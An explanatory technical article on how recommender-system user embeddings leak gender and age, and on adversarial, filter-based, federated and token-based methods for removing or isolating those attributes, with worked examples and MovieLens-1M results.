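# Separating protected attributes from user embeddings in recommender systems, and what it costs in accuracy

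## How a user embedding comes to reveal gender or age

A recommender system searches a large catalogue for the few films, songs, jobs or products that a particular person is likely to want. Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from the recorded choices of many people. To do this, the recommender learns a short list of numbers for each user, called the user embedding. *LEGO* (2025), a paper on removing several attributes at once, represents these embeddings as a matrix with one row for each user and one column for each dimension. Nobody assigns a meaning to the columns, and training adjusts the numbers until they predict choices well.

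Men and women, and people of different ages, choose somewhat different films. A user embedding that predicts these choices therefore tends to carry information about gender and age, even when no user has supplied either. Gender, age and race are protected attributes: characteristics that should not determine how well the system serves a person. Leakage is the degree to which someone can predict a protected attribute from an embedding. Leaving the attribute out of the inputs does not prevent leakage. In their survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2023) call this policy "fairness through unawareness" and note that researchers widely reject it because other data carry the same information implicitly.

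### Three ways to build the embedding

Matrix factorisation keeps a table with one vector for each user and one for each item. The predicted preference of a user for an item is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them number by number and add up the results. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, worked out how to train such a table when a shop or film site records only what people chose and never what they disliked. Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking, uses triples made up of a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. Write p for the user's vector, q⁺ for the chosen item's vector and q⁻ for the other item's. Training maximises the sum over triples of

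ln σ(p·q⁺ − p·q⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

less a penalty that keeps the vectors small. Apart from that penalty, each training step changes the user's vector by

α × (1 − σ(p·q⁺ − p·q⁻)) × (q⁺ − q⁻),

where α is the step size. The user's vector moves towards the chosen item and away from the other one, and it moves further when the model had the pair in the wrong order. The item vectors move as well. After many steps, items that the same people choose point in similar directions, and so do people who choose the same items.

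The variational autoencoder has no table of users. In the version that Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*, introduced, a neural network called the encoder takes a user's whole history as a row of ones and zeros, one for each item in the catalogue. It outputs a mean vector μ and a vector of spreads s. During training the model draws an embedding z = μ + ε × s, with ε random noise from a normal distribution, and a second network, the decoder, turns z into a probability for every item. The training objective is

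(log-probability of the items the user really chose) − β × (distance between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal one).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how tightly it constrains the embedding. Liang and colleagues got their best results with β below 1. For prediction, the recommender uses μ as the user embedding, a vector of 200 numbers in their experiments. The encoder can compute μ for a new user from a few clicks in one pass, without retraining.

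Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, treat the user's history as a sequence. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced the best-known example, SASRec. It looks up a vector for each past item, adds a vector for the item's position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of itself and everything before it. The output at the last position summarises the whole history and serves as the user embedding. Its dot product with each item's vector gives that item's score as the next choice. Kang and McAuley found that adding an explicit vector for each user did not improve accuracy.

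A later variant turns recommendation into a text task. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, trained P5, a model whose prompts refer to users and items by labels such as "user_23" and "item_7391". P5 splits each label into several tokens, which are small pieces of text, and gives each token a vector that depends on the rest of the prompt. No single vector represents the user, so Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *UP5*, averaged the vectors of the tokens in the user's label to get one they could study.

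### A worked example with six users

In this example, a romance has the vector (1, 0), a war film (0, 1) and a comedy (0, 0). Real training would learn these vectors too, but here they stay fixed. Six users' vectors start at (0, 0), and one training step of size 1 updates each vector using all of that user's pairs, ignoring the penalty. Every score starts at zero, so 1 − σ(0) = ½, and each pair contributes half the difference between its two film vectors. Ana chose only the romance. Her preference for it over the war film adds ½ × (1, −1), and her preference for it over the comedy adds ½ × (1, 0), so her vector becomes (1, −0.5).

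| User | Gender (never an input) | Films chosen | User vector | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | woman | romance | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| Bea | woman | romance, comedy | (0.5, −1) | 1.5 |
| Carl | man | romance | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| Dan | man | war film | (−0.5, 1) | −1.5 |
| Eli | man | war film, comedy | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Finn | man | comedy | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 |

For all six users, the vectors score the chosen films above the others. Ana's scores, for example, are 1 for the romance, 0 for the comedy and −0.5 for the war film. Suppose somebody knows the genders of Bea and Dan, sees that the last column is positive for her and negative for him, and guesses "woman" wherever it is positive. The guess is right for five of the six users. It is wrong for Carl, whose history is identical to Ana's, so no classifier could tell the two apart from their vectors.

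In the research literature, an attacker is a more elaborate version of that guesser, a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings to measure leakage. Plain accuracy is a poor score for it because always answering "man" would already get 67% here, compared with 83% for the rule's five correct answers out of six. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate within each group. The rule identifies 2 of 2 women and 3 of 4 men, so it scores (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875, while "always man" scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn woman gets a higher "woman" score than a randomly drawn man, with ties counting half. Of the eight woman-man pairs in the table, six are in the right order and two are ties, so the AUC is 7/8, also 0.875. With two classes, 0.5 on either measure means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction.

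### MovieLens-1M

The example assumes a difference in taste. Most researchers have tested whether real histories contain one by using the same data, GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), a stable benchmark of film ratings from the website MovieLens. According to its README, it holds 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 people who joined in 2000, each of whom rated at least 20 films. The users gave their gender, age and occupation voluntarily, and nobody checked the answers. The histories are also unusually long, which gives an attacker more clues. After light filtering, Kang and McAuley counted 163.5 ratings per user, against 7.6 for the Amazon beauty products they also studied.

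*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) reports that 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men and 1,709 are women. Guessing "male" for every user, without using the embedding, is right 71.7% of the time, so an attacker with that accuracy has shown no leakage. The corresponding figure for age is 34.7%, the share of users in the largest of seven age bands.

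Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, trained a matrix factorisation model on these data with Bayesian personalised ranking and then attacked its user vectors. The attacker reached 77.0% on gender with vectors of ten numbers and 77.8% with vectors of fifty. On age it reached 44.9%. Both results beat the baseline, though the gain on gender was a modest six points. Ganhör and colleagues attacked a variational autoencoder and obtained a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Their attacker's plain accuracy was 69%, lower than always guessing "male" would achieve, so a reader who looked only at plain accuracy would have concluded that the embedding did not reveal gender.

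Hua and colleagues compared how well a trained classifier could predict users' gender from several recommender designs. The AUC was 0.80 for a probabilistic form of matrix factorisation, 0.92 for SASRec, 0.79 for BERT4Rec (a transformer that reads the history in both directions) and 0.75 for P5. When they asked P5 directly for a user's gender, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, even though the classifier could extract the information from P5's token vectors. This version of P5 is small by today's standards and was trained on numeric labels without any descriptions of users or films, so its failure on direct questions is weak evidence about newer language models.

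The same experiments gave different results on a dataset of insurance purchases, where matrix factorisation vectors predicted gender with an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance, and marital status with an AUC of 0.71. Embeddings leak the attributes that correlate with users' choices, so a result about gender in films does not carry over to insurance.

Resheff and colleagues also prove that a recommender must leak the protected attribute if its predictions are informative enough, though the threshold is high. The proof uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the predictions carry more information about users' choices than the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known, they must also carry some information about the attribute. The embedding must carry at least as much, since the predictions are computed from it. Suppose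 a yes-or-no choice has one bit of uncertainty and gender accounts for 0.05 bits of it. The theorem then applies only to a recommender that captures more than 0.95 bits, which is close to perfect prediction. They conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks, but this is more than the theorem shows, and the evidence that ordinary recommenders leak comes from the measurements.

### Three harms

A leaky embedding can expose private facts about a user. Beková and Alves (2026) point out in *Encoded but Exposed* that companies frequently share user and item embeddings with outside service providers, partly because vectors look unreadable and so seem safe. A recipient who knows the gender of some users can train a model to predict gender from the embeddings, then apply it to everyone else. Sometimes an attacker can infer gender without the embedding. Resheff and colleagues imagine a stranger who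 glances at a screen and infers the owner's demographic and financial circumstances. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) inferred gender from lists of recommended films on MovieLens-1M with 76.4% accuracy, which is five points above the baseline but still wrong for nearly one user in four.

Stereotyped recommendations are a separate problem and can occur without an outsider. Vassøy and Langseth give the example of job recommendation, where past data may lead a system to associate one gender with lower wages or to show people mainly the careers that others of their gender have held. Ganhör and colleagues are also concerned about filter bubbles, in which each demographic group sees an increasingly narrow selection of its own.

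A recommender may also work less well for one group. In MovieLens-1M, men supply 75% of the ratings, so fitting men's tastes reduces a model's average error more than fitting women's. To detect this harm, one has to measure recommendation quality for each group, usually with two scores that Kang and McAuley define for a test in which they hide each user's most recent film and rank it among 100 random others. Hit@10 is the share of users whose hidden film lands in the top ten; random ordering would give 10/101, about 0.10. NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a higher place. With one hidden film, it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1) inside the top ten and zero below, so first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. A Hit@10 of 0.60 for men and 0.50 for women, for example, would show that the system works less well for women.

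SASRec reached a Hit@10 of 0.82 and an NDCG@10 of 0.59 on MovieLens-1M in that test. Liang and colleagues use a harder test, which hides a fifth of each test user's history and ranks the entire catalogue. Scores from different tests are not comparable, so the accuracy lost by removing an attribute can be measured only when one study tests the same recommender before and after the removal.

Two formal conditions state what fair treatment would require. Demographic parity asks for the same distribution of recommendations, or of their quality, in every group. For a job site that either shows or does not show an engineering post, the condition is

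P(shown | woman) = P(shown | man),

and a site that shows the post to 30% of women and 30% of men meets it. Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, define it as

P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z),

where L is the list of recommendations, Z the protected attribute with actual value z and alternative value z′, and X everything about the user that does not causally depend on Z. Their illustration is a college applicant whose result would stay the same if only the applicant's gender were reversed, with grades and recommendation letters unchanged. They prefer this to equal admission rates, because men and women may want to study different subjects. The drawback is that nobody can observe the reversed applicant. Li and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues after them, therefore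 aim for embeddings that carry no information about the attribute, which would be sufficient for counterfactual fairness, and Hua and colleagues use the attacker's AUC as the test.

### Four responses

Resheff et al. and Ganhör et al. try to remove the attribute from the embedding by training the recommender against a discriminator, a classifier trained to predict the attribute. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gradient passed from the discriminator to the recommender, so the embedding is updated to make the attribute harder to predict. Other researchers consider gender and age too useful for personalisation to discard, and supply the attribute as a separate input, with one learned vector shared by all users who have the same attribute value. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (2024) splits the user embedding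 into one factor for each attribute and a remainder meant to hold preferences without any of them. Li et al. propose removing an attribute only for users who ask, since one user may object to recommendations shaped by gender and another only to those shaped by age.

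## Removing the attribute with a discriminator

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) argue for removing protected attributes with the example of a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They say a user who presses it expects recommendations that do not depend on gender at all. In matrix factorisation, information about a user reaches a score only through the user's embedding. If that embedding is statistically independent of gender, so is every score computed from it. The platform therefore has to get only one vector per user right, instead of enforcing independence separately for what may be millions of items.

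Resheff and colleagues reach the same position by considering lending, where most countries forbid the use of characteristics such as gender. Leaving gender out of the inputs does not keep it out of the model, so they conclude that guaranteeing it had no influence requires showing that the information was absent altogether. The same reasoning applies to theft. Beková and Alves note that companies give embeddings to outside providers, and access rules no longer protect a copy once it is outside the company. If a vector contains no information about gender, no classifier can recover gender from it. Resheff and colleagues also hope that removal will improve recommendations, because a recommender that cannot rely on demographic stereotypes would have to learn more about the individual, but they left this for user tests to confirm.

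All of this assumes that removal succeeds. The usual way to attempt it is to train the recommender against a discriminator.

### The objective and the update rule

Write θ for the recommender's parameters, which include the user vectors, and ω for the discriminator's. L_rec is the recommendation loss, which is low when the recommender ranks chosen items above the others. L_disc is the discriminator's loss: for each user, minus the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the user's true attribute value. The two models then share one objective with opposite aims:

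min over θ, max over ω: L_rec(θ) − λ × L_disc(θ, ω).

The discriminator controls only ω, so it can raise this expression only by lowering L_disc, that is, by predicting the attribute better. The recommender lowers the expression by recommending well and by making the discriminator predict the attribute poorly. The removal strength λ sets the balance between these two goals. With λ = 0, the recommender trains as usual. Resheff and colleagues point out that with a negative λ, it would learn to encode both the attribute and the user's taste.

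Gradient reversal handles both sides in a single pass. Resheff and colleagues took it from domain adaptation, where it makes a classifier ignore which dataset an example came from. A layer between the user embedding and the discriminator passes the vector through unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The discriminator's own weights still receive the ordinary gradient, so the discriminator keeps improving. The rule for a user's vector p becomes

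p ← p − α × (∂L_rec/∂p − λ × ∂L_disc/∂p),

where α is the step size. For several attributes, the second term is a sum over their discriminators. The item vectors follow the recommendation loss alone.

Ana, from the six-user example, has the vector (1, −0.5). Suppose the discriminator computes the probability of "woman" as σ(first number − second number), which gives 0.82 for Ana. Let α = λ = 1, and let the training pair be the romance she chose, (1, 0), and the comedy she did not choose, (0, 0).

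- The recommendation loss moves her vector by (1 − σ(1)) × (1, 0) = (0.27, 0).
- Ordinary training would help the discriminator by moving her vector by (1 − 0.82) × (1, −1) = (0.18, −0.18). Reversal turns this into (−0.18, 0.18).

Her new vector is (1.09, −0.32). The romance now scores 1.09 higher than the comedy, up from 1, and the discriminator's probability of "woman" falls from 0.82 to 0.80. Without reversal, the margin would have grown to 1.27 and the probability would have risen to 0.85. The update improves the ranking and hides her gender slightly, but it does less for each than an update aimed at that goal alone.

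Carl chose the same film as Ana and starts from the same vector, but he is a man. The discriminator gives him a 0.82 probability of being a woman, and this large error produces a large gradient. Ordinary training would reduce the error by moving Carl's vector by 0.82 × (−1, 1). Reversing the gradient moves it by (0.82, −0.82) instead, to (2.09, −1.32). A classifier can now tell Ana and Carl apart, which was impossible before the update, because the reversed gradient depends on each user's true gender and adds some of that information to the vectors.

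In a good training run, the discriminator learns that vectors far out in Carl's direction belong to men, and the next reversed gradient pulls his vector back. Removal depends on these back-and-forth adjustments settling down, which large steps can prevent. The risk is greatest in matrix factorisation, where each user's vector can move freely. A variational autoencoder computes the vector from the user's history, so Ana and Carl, who have the same history, would still share a vector however long the model trained. Ganhör and colleagues add gradient reversal to a variational autoencoder and call the resulting model Adv-MultVAE.

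### Gender and age on MovieLens-1M

Resheff and colleagues attached two linear discriminators, one for gender and one for seven age bands, to a matrix factorisation model trained with Bayesian personalised ranking. They then trained new classifiers of the same form on the finished user vectors. The table gives the percentage of users that these new classifiers labelled correctly.

| Attribute and vector length | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Always guessing the largest group |
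|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10 numbers | 77.0 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Gender, 50 numbers | 77.8 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |
| Age, 10 numbers | 41.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Age, 50 numbers | 44.9 | 36.5 | 34.6 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 34.7 |

With ten numbers per user, removal worked by this measure once λ reached 0.1. At λ = 1 the researchers also tried support vector machines, a decision tree, a random forest and gradient boosting, and the best of them classified 71.8% of users correctly by gender. But plain accuracy can miss leakage, as it did with Ganhör and colleagues' untreated autoencoder. An attacker with 71.7% accuracy may still be extracting some information about gender, and Resheff and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy, which would show whether it is.

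With fifty numbers per vector and λ = 1, the removal step increased leakage. The attacker identified gender for 86% of users and age for 70%, far more than from the untreated vectors. Resheff and colleagues suspect that a relatively high learning rate made training diverge, but they report no run with a lower rate. The additional information may have come from updates like Carl's. The untreated vectors reflect only what people watched, whereas the treated ones also received gradients computed from the users' true gender and age. If training never settles, some of that information remains in the vectors, and fifty numbers leave more room for it than ten. Whatever the cause, a larger λ does not guarantee less leakage. Resheff and colleagues advise choosing λ separately for each dataset and checking the result with a classifier that took no part in training.

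### Filters for several attributes

A model trained this way hides the same attributes for everyone. Bose and Hamilton wanted to let one user hide age and gender while another hides only age. With ten attributes there are 1,023 possible combinations, too many to train a separate recommender for each.

Their solution is one filter per attribute. A filter is a small neural network that takes a user embedding and returns a vector of the same length, ideally without the attribute in question. For a user who wants to hide a set S of attributes, the system averages the outputs of the relevant filters:

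filtered embedding = (1/|S|) × Σ f_k(e), summed over the attributes k in S,

where e is the original embedding, f_k is the filter for attribute k and |S| is the number of attributes in the set. Ten filters cover all 1,023 combinations.

When the system averages the outputs of the age and gender filters, gender can come back in, because the age filter is not trained to remove it. To prevent this, Bose and Hamilton draw a random set of attributes at every training step, including each with probability one half, and apply the discriminators for that set to the average. The filters thus learn to work in combination. Instead of using a reversal layer, they alternate between the two sides, with five discriminator updates for each update of the recommender, because fewer did not give the recommender a useful signal.

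Bose and Hamilton also prove that, if the networks are flexible enough and the discriminator always reaches its best performance, the embedding contains no information about the attribute in the limit as λ goes to infinity. They add that a filter could satisfy this condition by returning the same vector for every user, which would remove all information about the user and make the recommendations useless. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the attribute is removed when λ is small enough to preserve good recommendations.

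Bose and Hamilton measured leakage on MovieLens-1M by training new classifiers of the same size as the discriminators. These classifiers predicted gender from the unfiltered embedding with an AUC of 0.71. Training a model to remove gender alone lowered this to 0.53, and the combined filters for gender, age and occupation lowered it to 0.51. The attributes overlap, so a model trained to remove only age also lowered the AUC for gender, to 0.54. With the combined filters, the classifiers predicted age and occupation slightly less well than a rule that always picks the largest group. Filtering also raised the root mean squared error, which measures how far predicted star ratings are from the real ones, from 0.865 to 1.01. That is a 17% increase, although Bose and Hamilton describe the typical loss of accuracy as roughly 10%.

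Their results on other datasets were more mixed. One dataset was a month of Reddit comments by about 367,000 users, and the protected attributes were whether a user had commented in each of ten communities. The combined filters hid these attributes less well than separately trained models did, but they generalised to combinations left out of training, where the attacker's AUC was only 0.025 worse. On Freebase, a database of facts about people and things, the filters failed to remove the chosen attributes. The attacker's AUC fell only from 0.97–0.99 to about 0.8, while the average rank of the correct answer in the main task worsened from 285th to 542nd. The attributes were types of entity, such as "award nominee", which are presumably very relevant to predicting facts about an entity. Removal was much easier where the attribute was less closely related to the task, as gender is to film ratings.

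The proposal by Li, Chen and colleagues to remove an attribute only for users who ask also relies on filters.

### Filtering the films as well as the users

Bose and Hamilton train their filters together with the underlying embeddings, which means retraining the recommender. In *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider it nearly impossible for a large company to do this repeatedly. Their method, FairGo, takes finished user and item embeddings from any recommender and trains only the filters and discriminators. It averages the filters' outputs as Bose and Hamilton do. Because the original vectors stay fixed and all users' vectors pass through the same filters, two users with identical vectors get identical results, so the update that separated Carl from Ana cannot occur.

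Wu and colleagues' main concern is that a user's position in the network of users and films, where each rating is a link, can reveal the attribute even after it has been removed from the user's own vector. In the six-user example, suppose somebody erases all six user vectors but keeps the film vectors. Averaging the vectors of the films each person chose gives (1, 0) for Ana, (0.5, 0) for Bea and (0, 1) for Dan. The earlier rule, which guesses "woman" when the first number exceeds the second, is still right for five of the six users.

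Wu and colleagues trained attackers to predict the gender of MovieLens-1M users from their own vectors and from those of nearby films and users. The vectors came from a graph convolutional network, a recommender that repeatedly blends each user's vector with those of the films they rated, and each film's vector with those of its raters. The attackers reached an AUC of 0.70 with the user's own vector and 0.68 with the average of the vectors for the films the user had rated. The AUC fell to 0.58 with the vectors of other people who rated those films, and to 0.51, close to chance, at the third link.

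FairGo therefore filters the film vectors too, and trains its discriminators on each user's filtered vector and on an average of the filtered film vectors, weighted by that user's ratings. The filters have to prevent the discriminators from predicting the attribute from either one. A more elaborate version also includes the second link and uses a small neural network to combine the two levels.

With the simple version, a linear attacker predicted gender on MovieLens-1M with an AUC of 0.504, compared with 0.518 for Bose and Hamilton's method in the same experiment. With the elaborate version, the AUC was 0.501. These differences are small, and all three results are near chance. On the music site Last.fm, there was little information to remove. The attacker's AUC for gender on the graph network's embeddings fell from 0.570 to 0.535, while its F1 score for age (a combination of precision and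 recall) barely changed, from 0.472 to 0.467.

Filtering the film vectors protects only against someone who has the vectors, or against a later model that rebuilds a user's profile from them. Someone who knows which films a person watched can instead train a classifier on the titles to predict the protected attribute.

### Discriminators on users' own devices

In a federated recommender, ratings and clicks stay on the user's phone. Each phone trains on this data and sends model updates to a server, which combines them. The user embedding also stays on the phone, but it still encodes gender and age, so an attacker who obtains it can infer both. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) brings removal by discriminator to this setting, where two new problems arise.

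The first problem is instability. A discriminator that has not yet learned anything produces gradients that are close to noise, and reversing them damages the embedding without removing the attribute. Ganhör and colleagues avoid this by training the discriminator for a while before removal begins. That works less well when training is spread across phones, because each phone holds only one person's data. In these experiments the server selected a random 10% of users in each round, so the pretrained discriminator generalised poorly. Weak reversal left the attribute in the embedding, but making it stronger erased information about users' tastes.

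Li, Fang and colleagues first considered giving each user a separate reversal strength, based on the estimated distance between the user's vector and the discriminator's decision boundary. Computing this at every step would burden a phone, so they reduced it to a yes-or-no rule. The phone reverses the gradient at full strength if the discriminator guesses the user's attribute correctly, and not at all if it guesses wrong. They reason that a wrong guess means the discriminator has found nothing in that vector worth removing. The rule also limits the problem with Carl. Under plain reversal, one update left his vector and Ana's a full unit apart in each dimension. Under the new rule, Ana moves as before and Carl follows the recommendation loss alone, so the gap is only 0.18.

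In a test on MovieLens-1M, after the numbers of men and women were balanced, an attacker received the true gender of 20% of users and classified the rest. The attacker was a neural network with one hidden layer.

| Federated recommender | Attacker's balanced accuracy, before and after removal | NDCG@10, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| FedNCF (a learned vector for each user) | 0.70 → 0.51 | 0.390 → 0.352 |
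| FedVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 0.72 → 0.55 | 0.417 → 0.399 |
| FedRAP (shared item vectors with personal corrections) | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.238 → 0.244 |

Removal was nearly complete in FedNCF but clearly incomplete in FedRAP. FedRAP represents each user by a table of corrections to the item vectors, and to save computation the researchers gave the discriminator only a one-dimensional summary of that table. They suggest that both the table and the summary made the attribute harder to remove. Results for age, split into three bands, were similar. The attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.33 in FedVAE, which is chance for three classes, but only from 0.55 to 0.40 in FedRAP.

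Reversing the gradient for every user throughout training, instead of applying the yes-or-no rule, removed gender about as well but gave the worst recommendations, so the rule's main benefit is limiting the loss of accuracy. Pretraining the discriminator removed the least gender information. Averaged over three datasets, three recommenders and both attributes, the full method lowered NDCG@10 by 4.5%. An older method, which adds random noise to the model's parameters, lowered it by 20% and usually leaked more information about the attributes.

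The second problem is that training the discriminator can reveal the attribute. To train a shared discriminator, each phone sends the server its gradients, and in the final layer these depend on the predicted probability minus the true value. If the discriminator gives a woman a 0.6 probability of being a woman, that difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for "woman" and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for "man". The difference is negative only for the true gender, so its sign reveals the user's gender. In FedVAE, a server reconstructed gender from the gradients for up to 90% of users, even though the embeddings never left their phones.

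Replacing the discriminator's last layer with an ordinary variational autoencoder barely helped, because it adds noise to one part of the calculation but not to the mean. The server's success rate was still as high as 89%. Li, Fang and colleagues therefore also multiply the mean by random numbers centred on 1, some of them negative, so that signs in the gradient no longer reliably match the answer. The success rate fell to 58%, still somewhat better than chance. More noise would bring it closer to chance but would also weaken the discriminator, leaving more of the attribute in the embedding.

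### The labels that removal needs

Every method described so far requires users' true attribute values for training. The discriminator's loss compares its prediction with the user's true gender, so without that label there is no gradient to reverse. A film site that has never asked for gender would have to start collecting it to use these methods, and would then hold sensitive data it did not hold before.

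Resheff and colleagues defend the need for labelled examples. A method that removed every hidden trait connected with people's choices would leave nothing to base recommendations on, so somebody has to name the few traits to hide, which in practice means supplying examples. This explains why the platform must choose its attributes, but it does not help a platform without the data. Federated training partly solves this problem because each user's label can stay on the user's phone, but the user still has to supply the label, and the noise in the gradients has to protect it.

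Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, show that removal works badly with poor labels. They clustered the users of MovieLens-1M by their embeddings and used the clusters as gender labels, which were correct for 58% of users. Trained on these labels, Bose and Hamilton's method reduced an attacker's AUC on a matrix factorisation model only from 0.716 to 0.705, and FairGo reduced it to 0.711. In the original experiments, which used true labels, both methods had brought the AUC close to 0.5.

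Their own approach gets better labels from a language model. One prompt has the model generate several personas that differ in age, culture, profession and habits of thought. The model then takes on each persona in turn and predicts a user's gender from the list of films the user has watched. Another prompt summarizes the personas' reasons. Because the predictions contain errors, the system also learns a table for each persona that estimates how often it mistakes women for men and men for women, and uses these tables to correct the predictions.

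A single persona guessed gender correctly for 71.9% of users, almost exactly the rate for always answering "male". A majority vote among the personas reached 76.4%. The model was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. In a sample response, the model used Disney films, romances and a lack of action films as evidence that the user was a woman. A man who likes romances would probably get the wrong label for the same reason, so these labels partly reflect how well someone fits a stereotype.

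Xin and colleagues then use the labels to split each user embedding into a part that holds gender and a part meant to exclude it, and recommend from the second part alone. They separate the parts by reducing the mutual information between them and use no discriminator, so their experiment does not show how gradient reversal would perform with the same labels. On the matrix factorisation model, the attacker's AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.597. Recall@20, the share of a user's held-out films that appear in the top twenty, fell from 0.230 to 0.227. On Last.fm, the AUC fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, and recall dropped by 11%.

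A platform that has never asked its users about gender can use inferred labels to remove some of the gender information from its embeddings. To do this, it has to guess the gender of every user in its training data, and anyone who stole those guesses would get the information without having to attack the embeddings.

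## Keeping the attribute as a separate input token

Some recommenders generate a short explanation of why they suggest an item. The text generators are trained on customer reviews, and in Amazon's film reviews men tend to mention more features than women do. A generator trained on those reviews reproduces the difference, so women get less informative explanations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COFFEE*, try to close this gap while keeping gender as an input. COFFEE explains items that a recommender has already chosen and does not rank them, so its results apply to ranking only by analogy.

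Wang and colleagues object to removing the attribute with a discriminator because, although this makes the text fairer, it also damages personalisation by deleting wanted differences along with unwanted ones. In their view, explanations can reflect the different aspects of a game that men and women may care about, as long as the quality of the explanations does not depend on gender.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* makes a similar case about ranking. It argues, according to *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), that removing an attribute inevitably harms recommendations, because race, for example, can legitimately influence a person's cultural preferences. Its method divides the attribute's influence into fair and unfair causal paths and corrects only the unfair ones. COFFEE doesn't require a map of causal paths, but it does require someone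 to choose a measure of quality.

Write Q for that measure, u for the user, i for the item, a for the user's real attribute value and a′ for another value. If Y_a is an explanation written with value a, COFFEE aims for

P(Q(Y_a) | u, i, a) = P(Q(Y_a′) | u, i, a).

Li, Chen and colleagues define counterfactual fairness as requiring the whole recommendation list to have the same distribution after the protected attribute is changed, whereas this condition covers only the quality score. In training, Wang and colleagues enforce an even weaker requirement, that the two average scores match. A generator that always mentioned five features for men, and either none or ten with equal chance for women, would meet that requirement because both groups average five.

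For Q they count the distinct features an explanation mentions. They also considered length, grammar, redundancy and structure, but only the feature count was consistently related to how informative, detailed and helpful human raters found the explanations. The relationship held for both male and female raters.

### The token and the vector beside it

Wang and colleagues built their main version on PETER, a small two-layer transformer that generates explanations for recommendations (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2021, *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation*). Its input is a user token and an item token, each with its own learned vector, followed by the words of the explanation. An ordinary transformer trained on this input largely ignores the user and item tokens, because each appears far less often than common words, and it writes the same sentence for everyone. PETER is therefore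 also trained to predict all the words of the explanation, in any order, from the item's position. Because the user and item tokens can attend to each other, this task forces both vectors to carry information about the text.

COFFEE adds an attribute token in front of the user's own vector, r_u. All men share one learned vector, r_man, and all women share another, r_woman. r_u becomes a remainder embedding, which should hold personal preferences without gender. The full representation of a woman is the pair [r_woman, r_u].

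Nothing in this arrangement keeps gender out of r_u. It would still help to predict what the user writes, so training could store it in both places. Wang and colleagues therefore train a discriminator on r_u and minimise

L_gen + λ_D × log D(r_u, a),

where L_gen is the loss for writing the explanation and D(r_u, a) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the user's true gender. The discriminator tries to raise this sum while the generator lowers it, so COFFEE uses the same tool as the removal methods it criticises. The difference is that the generator can still get gender from the token, so cleaning r_u need not deprive it of the information.

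### A swap, step by step

After this first stage, Wang and colleagues freeze the user, item and attribute vectors and fine-tune the rest of the generator to improve quality. For each user and item, the generator produces several explanations with the user's real attribute token and several with the other token. The second set represents explanations for a counterfactual user with the same remainder embedding but the other gender.

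The loss at this stage includes a penalty, λ × |average Q with the real token − average Q with the swapped token|. Here λ weights equal quality, not attribute removal. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the penalty because the generator samples discrete words and the quality measure is a black box that returns only a score. Wang and colleagues therefore use policy learning, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each sampled text a reward and makes texts with higher rewards more likely.

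Suppose the generator explains a film to Bea, using three texts for each token. The feature counts here are invented.

| Token | Features mentioned | Average | Rewards | Rewards minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (Bea's own) | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −0.20, 0, +0.20 |
| Man (swapped) | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | −0.67, −0.80, −0.93 | +0.13, 0, −0.13 |

The gap is three features, and the "woman" side is worse. On the worse side, a text's reward is η × features ÷ 3, so more features raise the reward. On the better side, it is −(1 − η) × features ÷ 3, so more features lower it. The table uses η = 0.6. Subtracting each side's average reward makes training more stable. The generator then becomes more likely to write the four-feature text for a woman with Bea's preferences and less likely to write the seven-feature text for a man with the same preferences.

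With the weight η set to 1, the generator would close the gap only by writing fuller explanations for women, and with η set to 0, only by writing poorer ones for men. At 0.6, the pressure to improve the worse explanations is 1.5 times as strong as the pressure to degrade the better ones. Wang and colleagues used 0.6 for PETER on both Amazon datasets and 0.5 elsewhere, so training always put some pressure on their generators to make the better explanations worse.

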